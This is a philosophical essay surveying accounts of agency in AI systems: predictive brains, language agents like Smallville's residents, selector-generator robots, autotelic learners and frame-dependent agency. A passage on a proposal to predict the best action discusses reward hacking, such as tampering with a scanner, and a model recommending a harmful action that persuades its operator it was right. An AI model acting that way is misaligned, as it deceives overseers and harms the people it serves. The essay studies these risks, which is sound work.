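where k is how firmly it holds to the default. Suppose m is 37°C and o is 35°C. If k is 9, the best estimate is 36.8°C, which leaves an error of 3.6. Shivering can remove this error by raising o to 37. If k is 1/9, the estimate drops to 35.2°C and the error is only 0.4. If k is 0, the estimate drops to 35°C, no error remains, and action has nothing to correct.

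A generator trained only to predict is like the brain with k = 0, because training always changes the prediction to fit the data. Kulveit accepts that a predictor with no built-in preferences would explore a little and otherwise just make its surroundings more predictable. Active inference deals with this by adding *fixed priors*, predictions that experience can't change. Evolution fixed a few of them, such as a normal body temperature, and the brain learns the rest. Someone who has learned to wear a sweater in cold weather predicts wearing one and so picks one up on the way out.

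Filan objects that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires should lead us to change the world. If the brain only predicted seeing a cup, looking at a picture of one would fulfill that prediction. In the formula, a belief differs from a desire only in the size of k. The theory can use one calculation for both, but something outside the calculation has to decide which predictions to hold fixed. Those predictions also have to be about something a picture can't provide, such as warmth.

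Fixed priors therefore act as the selector, and they are similar to rewards. If a system's preferences give a probability of 0.8 to having tea and 0.2 to having none, acting on them is much like seeking a reward that is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39 higher for tea. *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) recommends active inference as a way for AI systems to learn from experience without people continually designing rewards, but somebody would still have to supply the preferences. Training by reward would also let the system find out by trial which intermediate steps lead to the preferred outcomes, even where its model of the world is wrong.

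### The slow loop in language models

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models are unusual active inference systems. Their training reduces prediction error, and their outputs act on the world. People post the outputs online, carry out plans models write, and connect models to other software. Some of the resulting text ends up in the training data of later models. The writer whose essay popularised the simulator view agreed with much of the comparison to active inference in a comment on a forerunner of the paper, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*.

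According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models lack a tight loop from action back to perception. When you move your hand, you see it move at once. A language model can read the results of its actions within a conversation, but its weights stay the same, and in 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year. The loop would tighten if model outputs on the web went into the next model's training, and tighten further if developers retrained a model on its own conversations. It would be tightest if a model learned continuously from users' replies.

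Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter loops would make models more aware of themselves. They compare a model to a person watching dozens of security cameras, who could wave to find out which figure on the screens is them. They also predict that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if developers didn't try to make them more like agents. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues see a deeper difference between these models and living things, which learn their models of the world through purposeful action, so that what they learn matters to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear as the loop tightens.

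A tighter loop can move the world towards a model's predictions. Suppose 55% of people prefer café A to café B, and a model names A as the more popular. If 40% of people follow its answer and the rest choose as before, A's share rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 73%. The next model, trained on that year's reports, will name A with more confidence.

But this doesn't show that the model is trying to make its predictions come true. Suppose the 40% avoid the café the model names because they expect a queue. Naming A cuts A's share to 33%, so the next model names B. That cuts B's share to 27%, so the model after that names A again. A system that acted to make its answers true would keep naming A, because A's 33% is higher than B's 27%. Ordinary retraining keeps alternating, because it fits each model to the latest reports and gives no credit to an earlier answer for making those reports easier to predict.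 Developers could supply some of that credit by keeping the versions that predicted best after a year of use, but they would then be selecting models by their results.

### Goals stored as sentences

A *language agent* gets its goals more directly, because someone writes them down. It consists of a language model and a fixed program that stores text and calls the model repeatedly. The standard example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its 25 residents has a biography, some goals and a memory file, and the program runs each resident as follows:

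1. It records what the resident observes as sentences in the memory file.
2. It has the model score memories for importance, from 1 to 10, and selects those that bear on the present situation.
3. From time to time, it has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and adds them to the file.
4. It puts the biography, goals and selected memories in a prompt, has the model write a plan and then an action, and carries out the action in the town.

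One resident, Isabella, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Her system invited the other residents, collected their suggestions and worked them into the plan. It had no goal selector trained by reward. The program and the stored goal filled that role, with help from the generator, whose plans became part of its later goal inputs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such systems have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. The table applies these theories to the party.

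| Theory | What wanting a party requires | Does Isabella's system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes good sense as a rational attempt to hold a party | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal state that means "there is a party" and has the right effects on behaviour | Yes |
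| David Lewis's functionalism | A state that does what common sense says a desire does | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right behaviour and thinking, and also tendencies to have certain conscious experiences | At most a borderline case, unless it is conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that works as desires do in the scientific account of human minds | Perhaps not |

Representationalism fits these systems unusually well because Isabella's goal is an English sentence in a file, while researchers have to look hard for anything like a sentence in a human brain. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) adds that a stored sentence counts as a desire because of how the program uses it. Suppose a programmer made the file store the opposite of every goal and reversed each one before the model saw it. The file would contain an instruction to avoid holding a party, but Isabella would still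 send the invitations. By this reasoning, the sentence in the file would be a desire for a party, despite its meaning in English.

### Wanting a party or describing someone who does

In reply, Butlin accepts part of this. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin's later work counts the residents of Smallville as agents. Butlin still requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, but this learning can take place in a system's memories. Suppose Isabella invites people at eight in the morning and finds that they are too busy to talk. Her system records this, and the next day it sends her out in the afternoon. The system has learned from the consequences of an action without a numerical reward, and it stored the lesson as a sentence instead of a change in weights.

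According to Butlin, such a goal is not yet a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he finds nothing good in doing so and it serves none of his other concerns. The man's state combines with his beliefs to cause action, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to act. Butlin therefore proposes two further conditions for a desire. The process that selects actions must have the function of finding actions that serve the goal, and the system must acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. The residents fail the second condition, because designers fixed their goals and the reflection step changes only their memories.

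Whether they meet the first condition depends on what the language model learned in training. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a model can infer the beliefs and desires of a text's likely author and use them to predict the next words. For such a model, "Isabella wants to hold a party" may only be evidence about how a character named Isabella behaves. Butlin leaves open whether models reason about how to reach a goal or only imitate people who do.

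An experiment could help to distinguish a system that is pursuing the party from one that is portraying Isabella. Suppose the biography adds that Isabella is forgetful. The first system would make up for this, perhaps by writing a guest list. The second would have her forget to invite people, even though the model could easily have kept track of them. Both might do well with a competent Isabella, so the party in Smallville doesn't show which kind of system produced it.

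*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models gave consistent answers when choosing between outcomes, such as how many lives to save. But the quality of their work didn't change when better work would bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred. It did change when the prompt told them to play a role or to try harder. This supports the view that a role can direct a model more strongly than its stated preferences do. However, the experiment didn't test goals that a program stores and puts in every prompt.

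According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about characters by holding that something lacks mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out puppets and characters in novels but, they argue, not language agents, because no designer had beliefs about each particular output. That seems right about the designers, but the language model could also be the puppeteer. If the model has beliefs and desires about what Isabella should do next, she is its puppet. The argument that Isabella has desires therefore works best if the model that writes her lines has no desires of its own.

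Others doubt that storing text is enough to make a model an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents inherit the unpredictability of their models, and that we shouldn't treat them as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that language models are not yet agents, but that adding modules to Park's architecture might produce one.

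Smallville is also an imperfect test of whether agency needs reward, because it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already trained with rewards based on people's ratings. A cleaner test would run the same program with a model trained only to predict text.

Some language agents come close to learning from reward in another way. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, has GPT-4 write instructions for making new items. It saves the instructions that work in a library and can reuse them as single steps in longer plans. GPT-4's weights don't change, but keeping what succeeds and dropping what fails is much like giving a reward of 1 or 0.

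Reward training could teach a language agent skills that nobody can describe, but it could also give the agent goals that nobody intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which a system learned by reward to collect apples in a world full of monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which protected it from the monsters, and kept collecting them in a world without monsters. A language agent with the goal "collect apples" and a record that there are no monsters has no reason to collect shields. But language agents have this advantage only if the model uses those sentences to work out what to do, and Butlin leaves open whether it does.

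### Asking which action people would judge best

A 2026 proposal also puts the goal in the prompt, but has the model predict a judgement instead of a character's behaviour. The aim is to avoid *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a system rewarded for the happiness a brain scanner registers might tamper with the scanner.

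Developers would first train a model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions. Some questions would have answers that nobody knows yet, such as the temperature in four months, so that the model learns to predict reality and not just what people say about it. A separate program would give the model the program's latest observation and a description of the operator's values, ask for the best action, roughly the one that people would judge best in hindsight, and then carry it out.

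The exact question matters. In the two-box game, the best policy is to look first, for a return of 0.9. But once people know that the prize was in box 1, they may say that the best action was to open box 1 immediately, which would have earned 1. If people judge this way, then before the round "open box 1" and "open box 2" each have a 50% chance of being judged best, and "look" has no chance. The system would therefore open a box blindly and earn 0 on average.

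The proposal's wording avoids this by defining the best action as the one with the highest expected value, given what the model could know at the time. Looking is then the best action, so the system looks. The weights are the same, and only the question has changed. If someone asked which action people would judge worst, the same model would supply plans for sabotage. The goal therefore lies in the question and the description of values. These take the place of the selector, although they never change in response to results.

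For the system to be safe, the model has to predict without trying to make its predictions true. The proposal includes a test for this, in which someone asks the model whether the next card they put on the table will be a heart. They tell the model that they will put down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". A model that chose its answer in order to be right would say "yes", because that answer is guaranteed to be correct. According to the proposal, a mere predictor would say "no", because three quarters of random cards are not hearts.

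But the right prediction depends on what the model expects to answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of y, the probability of a heart is

y + (1 − y)/4

This is more than 1/2 whenever y is more than 1/3. A model should predict a heart if it expects to say "yes" and no heart if it expects to say "no", and either prediction would be correct. Answering "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a model is trying to influence the outcome. One concession in the proposal is that a predictor with no expectation about its own answer might behave like an agent.

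The same circularity could be dangerous. Suppose one action would harm the operator but also persuade the operator that it was right. If the model recommends that action, people will judge it best in hindsight, and the model's prediction will come true. The proposed remedy is to train the model on examples of such situations with the correct answers, and to have a person and several earlier versions of the model approve each new example.

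The system would also learn from its own experience. After an action, a person or an earlier model would work out what would have been best, and the developers would add that answer to the training data. This is supervised learning, but the correct answer depends on the action's results. On Butlin's 2022 view, the resulting system would probably not be an agent, for the same reason that copies of trained agents are not. Under the causal definition, it could be one, since a model that learned of a higher penalty for looking would recommend something else.

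Reward training would add a check on predictions about actions that the system otherwise never takes. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a related design, in which a program has the model predict the return from each possible action and carries out the action with the highest predicted return. A reply to the essay points out that this design can leave a wrong prediction uncorrected. Suppose the system can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and the model wrongly predicts that taking the ten will bring nothing. The system takes the five every time and receives five dollars as predicted, so it never gets evidence against its prediction about the ten. A selector trained by reward can avoid this by sometimes trying actions at random.

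### Choosing goals without learning to choose them

On some accounts, therefore, a system can be a minimal agent without a reward-trained selector. On Butlin's later view, the residents of Smallville are agents because they learn from consequences through their memories. On the causal definition, a system that acts on answers to a fixed question can be an agent if it adapts to changes it knows about. Active inference gives less support for this conclusion because it explains action only after evolution or a designer has determined which predictions to hold fixed.

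But all three routes need something to determine which outcomes count as good. Without its fixed priors, the predictive brain would have no reason to keep warm, and without a description of values, the question about the best action would have no definite answer. Isabella's case is less clear, because if someone deleted her goals, the model would still write her a plausible day based on her biography and on what people like her usually do. Her goals would then come from the people whose lives and stories are in the training data.

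These systems don't need to learn from reward which goal to choose. Such learning is most useful when nobody can say in advance which goals will work, as in the grid-world experiment. When someone can describe the goal in a sentence, a generator that can interpret the sentence may not need a selector.

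## Which part is the agent, and whose goals it pursues

When the robot in the two-box game looks for the prize and then opens the right box, at least four candidates could be considered the agent. The first is the selector, which chose to look. The second is the selector and generator together, which produced the movement. If the generator is a language model, the third is a simulated character, which may be the one that seems to want something. The fourth is the person who decided that the prize was worth 1 and the frog −1.

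### The selector and its tool

Engineers who train a selector usually treat the generator as part of its environment. If we follow them, the selector is the agent and the generator is its tool. This fits how the system learns, because a selector in training adapts when someone swaps the generator's responses. Some selectors can also work with a generator they weren't trained with. The tax selector that Asawa and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 mini also improved the answers of GPT-5.2.

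But most of the skill is in the tool, which here is the generator. The two-box selector is just seven numbers, with no information about lids or arms. A carpenter without a saw still knows what a shelf is, but for the selector "look" is only a label for one of three options. The label means looking because the generator responds to it by lifting a lid, so we can't say what the selector has chosen without mentioning the generator.

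### The two together

The combined system does lift lids and win prizes, and people who work beside the robot deal with the whole system. Similarly, we say that a pianist played a sonata and don't credit the part of the brain that chose the piece.

The two parts respond to reward very differently. The robot keeps tapping the lid even if every tap reduces the reward. This makes sense if we separate the selector, which learned from reward, from the generator, which didn't. It would be a puzzling mistake if the whole system were pursuing reward.

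It is also unclear what makes a combined system the same one over time. Perrier and Bennett argue that before calling anything an agent, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it over time and recognise it when it starts up again. For an agent that consists only of repeated calls to a language model, they find no clear boundary between the agent, the model, the user's prompts and the environment that the text describes. A selector helps because its weights persist from one run to the next, but then the selector provides the continuity. If we replace the generator, we could describe the result as the same agent with a new tool or as a new agent that includes the old selector.

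### The character

A character in a text is much easier to describe as wanting something. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the simulator view to AI assistants. On their account, the "Assistant" people talk to is a character that developers refine through further training, and it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to that character. They leave open whether the model also has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to further them, or only works out what the Assistant would probably do.

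Keeling and Street (2026) give the fullest argument for treating the character as the agent, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They follow Dennett in holding that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it gives the most efficient and reliable predictions. They test this on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. We can predict the Queen's lines from her desire for order at court. But we can predict them equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen. Because this second approach also covers the moments when Roberta steps out of the role, we don't need to attribute a separate mind to the Queen.

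Keeling and Street argue that with a language model, nobody is in Roberta's position. They cite evidence that a trained model's output outside conversations often makes no psychological sense, which suggests that the model has no unified mind behind its characters. The character's own beliefs and desires then give the best predictions, so the character has a mind, at least if Dennett's view is right.

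The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting companion is an illusion, because different data centres may process successive replies in a conversation. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation and not inside any one model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. The character's words can also influence the model. Dumas recounts anecdotes about stories in which a character writes in a magic book that supposedly controls the plot. The words do affect what happens next, because they become part of the model's context.

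Adding a selector may fill Roberta's position again. In the text adventure, for example, the selector might have the generator play sometimes a burglar and sometimes a locksmith, depending on which is more likely to get the door open. The burglar wants jewels and the locksmith wants to be paid. Neither wants the reward, so what the selector has learned, rather than either character's goal, explains why the door keeps opening in episode after episode. But the selector doesn't make the characters redundant in the way that Roberta makes the Queen redundant, because nobody could predict the burglar's next sentence from the selector's weights.

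The character also can't be the agent in every combined system. There is no character when a selector chooses noise for a robot arm that puts a cube in a bowl.

### Whoever set the reward

The system arguably pursues the goal of the person who set the reward, because the goal began with them and a selector in training changes its behaviour when they change the reward. *Agency in Humans and AI* observes that people still specify most AI systems' goals from outside, leaving the systems free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

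This candidate is most attractive when we ask who is responsible for what happened. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments and acts for reasons. On this view, language models get their apparent meaning only from people, and picking outputs at random isn't choosing them. A selector also draws its goal input at random from a probability distribution, so that draw can't make it responsible either. Anyone who agrees with Keshet will look for responsibility among the people who built and used the system.

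The person who sets a reward doesn't carry out the actions that earn it, just as a manager who sets a sales target doesn't make the sales. That person may be asleep when the robot acts, and may not know that looking first is a good idea. In the grid-world experiment, the reward for finishing a list of subgoals didn't specify which one to choose next. A system can also acquire aims that nobody intended, like the learner that kept collecting shields in a world without monsters. Its history of rewards can explain that behaviour, but the goals of the person who set the reward can't.

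### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of disagreement. They start from the definition that Barandiaran and two co-authors proposed in 2009 and divide agency into four properties: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

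In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person uses a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learner is a neural network, we could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only around the last few layers.

A bird flapping its wings differs from a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball because the bird is the source of its action. The causal method in *Discovering Agents* can make this distinction precise, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that its result depends on which variables someone includes in the model.

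An observer can too easily find goals in a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if its goal were 20°, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. If every outcome earned a reward of zero, any behaviour would be optimal. To separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring goals that help explain what the system does.

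Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A frozen policy responds differently to different inputs but always applies the same rule, so it adapts only if changes in its responses count.

The table applies the four properties to the two-box robot under two boundaries.

| Property | Boundary around the selector | Boundary around selector and generator |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Its outputs are goal inputs, and the generator is outside | Its outputs are movements, and only the boxes and their contents are outside |
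| Source of action | It is the source of the request to look, but not of the taps on the lid | It is the source of the whole movement, taps included |
| Goal | The highest reward available, given how the generator responds to each request | The prize, although the taps don't serve this goal |
| Adapting | In training, its whole policy can change; once frozen, it only responds to what looking reveals | In training, its choice of requests can change, but not how it carries them out |

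The boundary also affects how far the same system falls short of the best possible policy. In the earlier example, the best available prompt makes the generator write "open drawer" 30% of the time. If that command earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a selector that always picks this prompt averages 0.3. This is the best possible policy if the boundary runs around the selector. If the boundary includes the generator, the actions are commands, and the best policy writes "open drawer" every time and earns 1, so the same system falls short by 0.7. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Jiang showing that a learner's optimal policy can depend on the boundary in this way.

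One objection is that this makes agency arbitrary, a word Abel and colleagues themselves use for the choices in a frame. If any frame is allowed, a rock can be an agent, and we can get whatever answer we like about the combined system. The closest they come to a reply is to suggest that researchers could turn Dennett's idea into a formal principle, which would favour frames that predict or explain more. They admit that it is unclear which principles are defensible, and they have not yet defined frames mathematically.

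The suggestion rules out the rock as an agent, because attributing a goal to it adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. But it doesn't favour one boundary for the robot. We need to know about the selector to predict what will happen when the penalty for looking rises, and about both the selector and the generator to predict whether the robot will knock over a vase beside the box. Speed also depends on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and we don't yet have such rules for agency.

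Still, the choice of boundary doesn't change everything. Under either boundary in the table, only the choice of requests has learned from reward.

### Goals of the system's own

Drawing a boundary around a system doesn't settle whose goals it pursues. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the 2009 definition to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. Their paradigm case of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium's chemistry continually rebuilds it, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it sustains this process, and poison is bad because it disrupts it. Swimming towards sugar helps keep the process going, so the bacterium's boundary, goals and actions all originate in the way it rebuilds itself.

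Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person's habits, like chemical processes, can form a network that sustains itself. For example, a philosopher works on a difficult paragraph partly to remain a philosopher, and this gives the work a standard of success that biology alone doesn't provide.

A language model, they argue, fails on the first two counts and partly fails on the third. It doesn't produce or maintain itself, and its outputs don't change its weights after training. Someone else chose the error function that defines its success, and failure doesn't endanger it. It mostly reacts to prompts. They concede that a harness with memory and planning makes the model more of a source of its own behaviour, because the model can then rewrite the text it will respond to later. They also grant that their verdict depends on a theory of mind that emphasises bodies and self-maintenance. Someone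 who thinks minds consist of information processing, they say, would find it hard to deny that language models are agents.

A selector makes the most difference to where behaviour starts, because it can send the generator one goal input after another without waiting for anyone to write a prompt. Its own activity also changes it, a little like forming a habit, because looking led to prizes and the prizes made looking more likely. But the selector doesn't depend on prizes to survive. If they stopped coming, its seven numbers would change, but it wouldn't break down. Its reward is also as external as the generator's error function, and Barandiaran and Almendros mention externally defined reinforcement as one reason language models fall short of agency.

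We could try to give the robot something to lose by having it find its own charger. If it chose badly, its battery would run out and it would stop. This is closer to the bacterium's situation, but a bacterium that runs out of energy breaks down, whereas the robot can sit in a cupboard for a year and then carry on as before.

### From the prompt to the reward

Millière and Buckner (2024) make a narrower objection in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They note that systems such as the residents of Smallville store goals and break them into smaller ones, but lack full autonomy because their behaviour "remains ultimately grounded in a human-written prompt". In their view, whether it is wrong to call such systems agents depends on how demanding our notion of agency is.

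If this objection is taken literally, a selector answers it by choosing the prompts. But a person wrote the reward, so the system now depends on people for its reward instead of its prompts.

A learned selector can have intermediate goals that no person gave it, even though its final goal comes from the engineer. Suppose one engineer writes the prompt "look first, then open the box with the prize", while another only sets the rewards and lets a selector learn which goals to choose. Only the first engineer has to know that looking helps. If looking stopped revealing where the prize was, the robot with the fixed prompt would keep looking until someone changed its instructions, whereas a selector still in training would learn to stop.

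van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have a different idea of what makes a goal the system's own. In their model, every agent starts with goals that a designer or evolution gave it. It becomes an agent by forming new goals as it pursues the old ones. Three things influence which goals it forms and what it does:

- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its *adaptive repertoire*, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which can grow
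- its environment, which its actions can change.

A capuchin monkey starts with the goal of finding food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then form the new goal of cracking open any object it finds. An octopus that has caught prey by hunting with certain fish may start looking for those fish when it hunts. Because each animal has its own history, we can predict roughly what octopuses will do, but never exactly what a particular octopus will do.

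This model and the one from Barandiaran and Almendros differ on the bacterium. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but react to things like light the way their species does, regardless of individual experience. The bacterium's goals are its own in the sense that its survival depends on them, but not in the sense that they come from its experience.

A selector does better on the second test. Its weights record its own trials, and two selectors that start out identical will choose differently after training in different games. An external reward doesn't disqualify it, because every agent starts with goals from elsewhere. To pass, though, it must also form new goals, and the two-box selector can only choose from a list of three. It can learn that looking is worthwhile, but unlike the capuchin, it can't extend a successful method to things that aren't on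 the list. A selector that writes its own prompts has more room to do this. Freezing either kind also stops its weights from recording anything new.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil find a similar limitation in most language agents, which developers prepare as general types for particular tasks. They think a case can be made that the residents of Smallville are genuine agents inside their simulation, because each resident's plans depend on its own memories. Even there, residents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or added false details.

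Leaving out the task doesn't by itself give a system goals of this kind. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes language agents that ran in a continuous loop with a lasting memory and no assigned task. They fell into three patterns: carrying out projects, investigating their own workings, and philosophising. The patterns were consistent across runs and models, with measurable differences between model families. This suggests that the goals came mainly from the models' training, and much less from an individual agent's experiences.

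### Learners that invent their own goals

Some researchers build *autotelic* learners (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which set themselves goals and practise them. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues put one called LMA3 in a simulated kitchen, where it acts through text commands for 25 steps per episode. Nobody gives it a list of goals or a reward for any particular result.

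LMA3 starts with random actions. After each episode, a language model reads what happened and describes up to ten things the learner achieved, such as slicing a potato. These descriptions become goals to practise. After 4,000 episodes, the language model starts to propose harder goals, each a sequence of two to four things the learner can already do. It also judges whether the learner has succeeded, which determines the reward.

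LMA3 reverses the roles of selector and generator. Its generative model chooses the goals, and a policy that learns from reward carries them out. LMA3 learned a wide variety of skills, including some for goals that no engineer had written down.

Humans still influence the learner's goals, but less directly. Colas and colleagues use the language model as a rough stand-in for human culture, because they think a learner on its own would not come to care about what people care about. They also included example goals in the language model's instructions, and could steer the learner towards more abstract goals by making the examples more elaborate. They point out that people also get most of their goals, such as finishing college or playing the piano, from others.

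Later systems go further in some respects. *HERAKLES* (2025) trains both the part that works at the level of goals and the part that carries them out, and turns mastered goals into reusable skills. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) extends a pretrained language agent so it can write its own tasks, but says only that such agents appear to choose their own goals.

We could also build an autotelic selector by rewarding it for proposing goals that the combined system can only just learn, but somebody would still have chosen that reward. However many layers we add, a rule that the system didn't choose will determine which goals are worth having, though Sebo's reply about people applies here too. A more informative question is how far a system can revise its goals. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, natural agents change their final goals as well as their plans, which helps them adapt to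 new circumstances. A selector with a fixed reward can learn new intermediate goals, but training gives it no incentive to change the final one.

### Five dimensions

If a system can have more or less control over its goals, a single judgment about its agency leaves out a lot. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung therefore proposes describing a system along five dimensions. The table scores three systems on these dimensions. The bare generator is a language model that answers a person's prompts. The one-choice system has a selector that picks one of ten prompts whenever a user submits a sentence to label. The many-choice system is the two-box robot, which chooses to look and then chooses a box.

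| Dimension | Bare generator | One-choice system | Many-choice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbances | Minimal at most | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy: starting to act without someone else's prompting, and learning new goals | None | None | Minimal |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without a person's help | None | None | High, if nobody supervises the robot |
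| Planning: learned sensitivity to instrumental value | None | None | Minimal |
| Intentionality: having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Dung interprets goal-directedness fairly broadly and says that we can best predict a large language model's behavior by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. The same seems true of a model that only predicts text. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a condition for having any of the other dimensions of agency, so a robot that moves at random isn't an agent, even if it needs nobody's help. If predicting text isn't a goal, the bare generator isn't an agent either.

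Both selectors steer towards reward, and in training they stop choosing a goal input once it no longer earns reward. To score high on goal-directedness, they would have to compare the outcomes of their options before choosing, as the R-Max selector does.

The one-choice system scores nothing for autonomy or efficacy because it waits for a sentence and gives its label to a person. The robot has minimal autonomy because it continues through a round on its own but can't develop new final goals. It has efficacy because it opens real boxes. In a video game, its efficacy would be low, since Dung gives less weight to effects on a virtual world. The robot also scores on planning because it learned to look in order to get a later prize, and Dung follows Butlin in requiring that a system learn this sensitivity to later rewards.

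Dung considers it sufficient for intentionality that a system has beliefs it can combine with different motives and can reflect on its reasons. In the two-box robot, the generator holds the information and the selector holds the motives. The generator may have learned a lot about boxes and lids, but the selector can use that information only by sending one of three requests. Nothing in the system can evaluate whether looking is a good reason to expect a prize.

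Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If predicting text counts as a goal, the one-choice system ties with the bare generator, and the robot ranks above both. But the robot's scores for autonomy and efficacy come from having a body and a program that keeps it running. It would get the same two scores if a hand-written program instructed the same generator to look and then open a box. The online-shop assistant of Sayana and colleagues has a selector that writes instructions once and leaves the generator to act for many steps. A system like that would also get those scores if it ran without a person's help. The robot's planning score, however, depends on the selector having learned to make one choice for the sake of the next.
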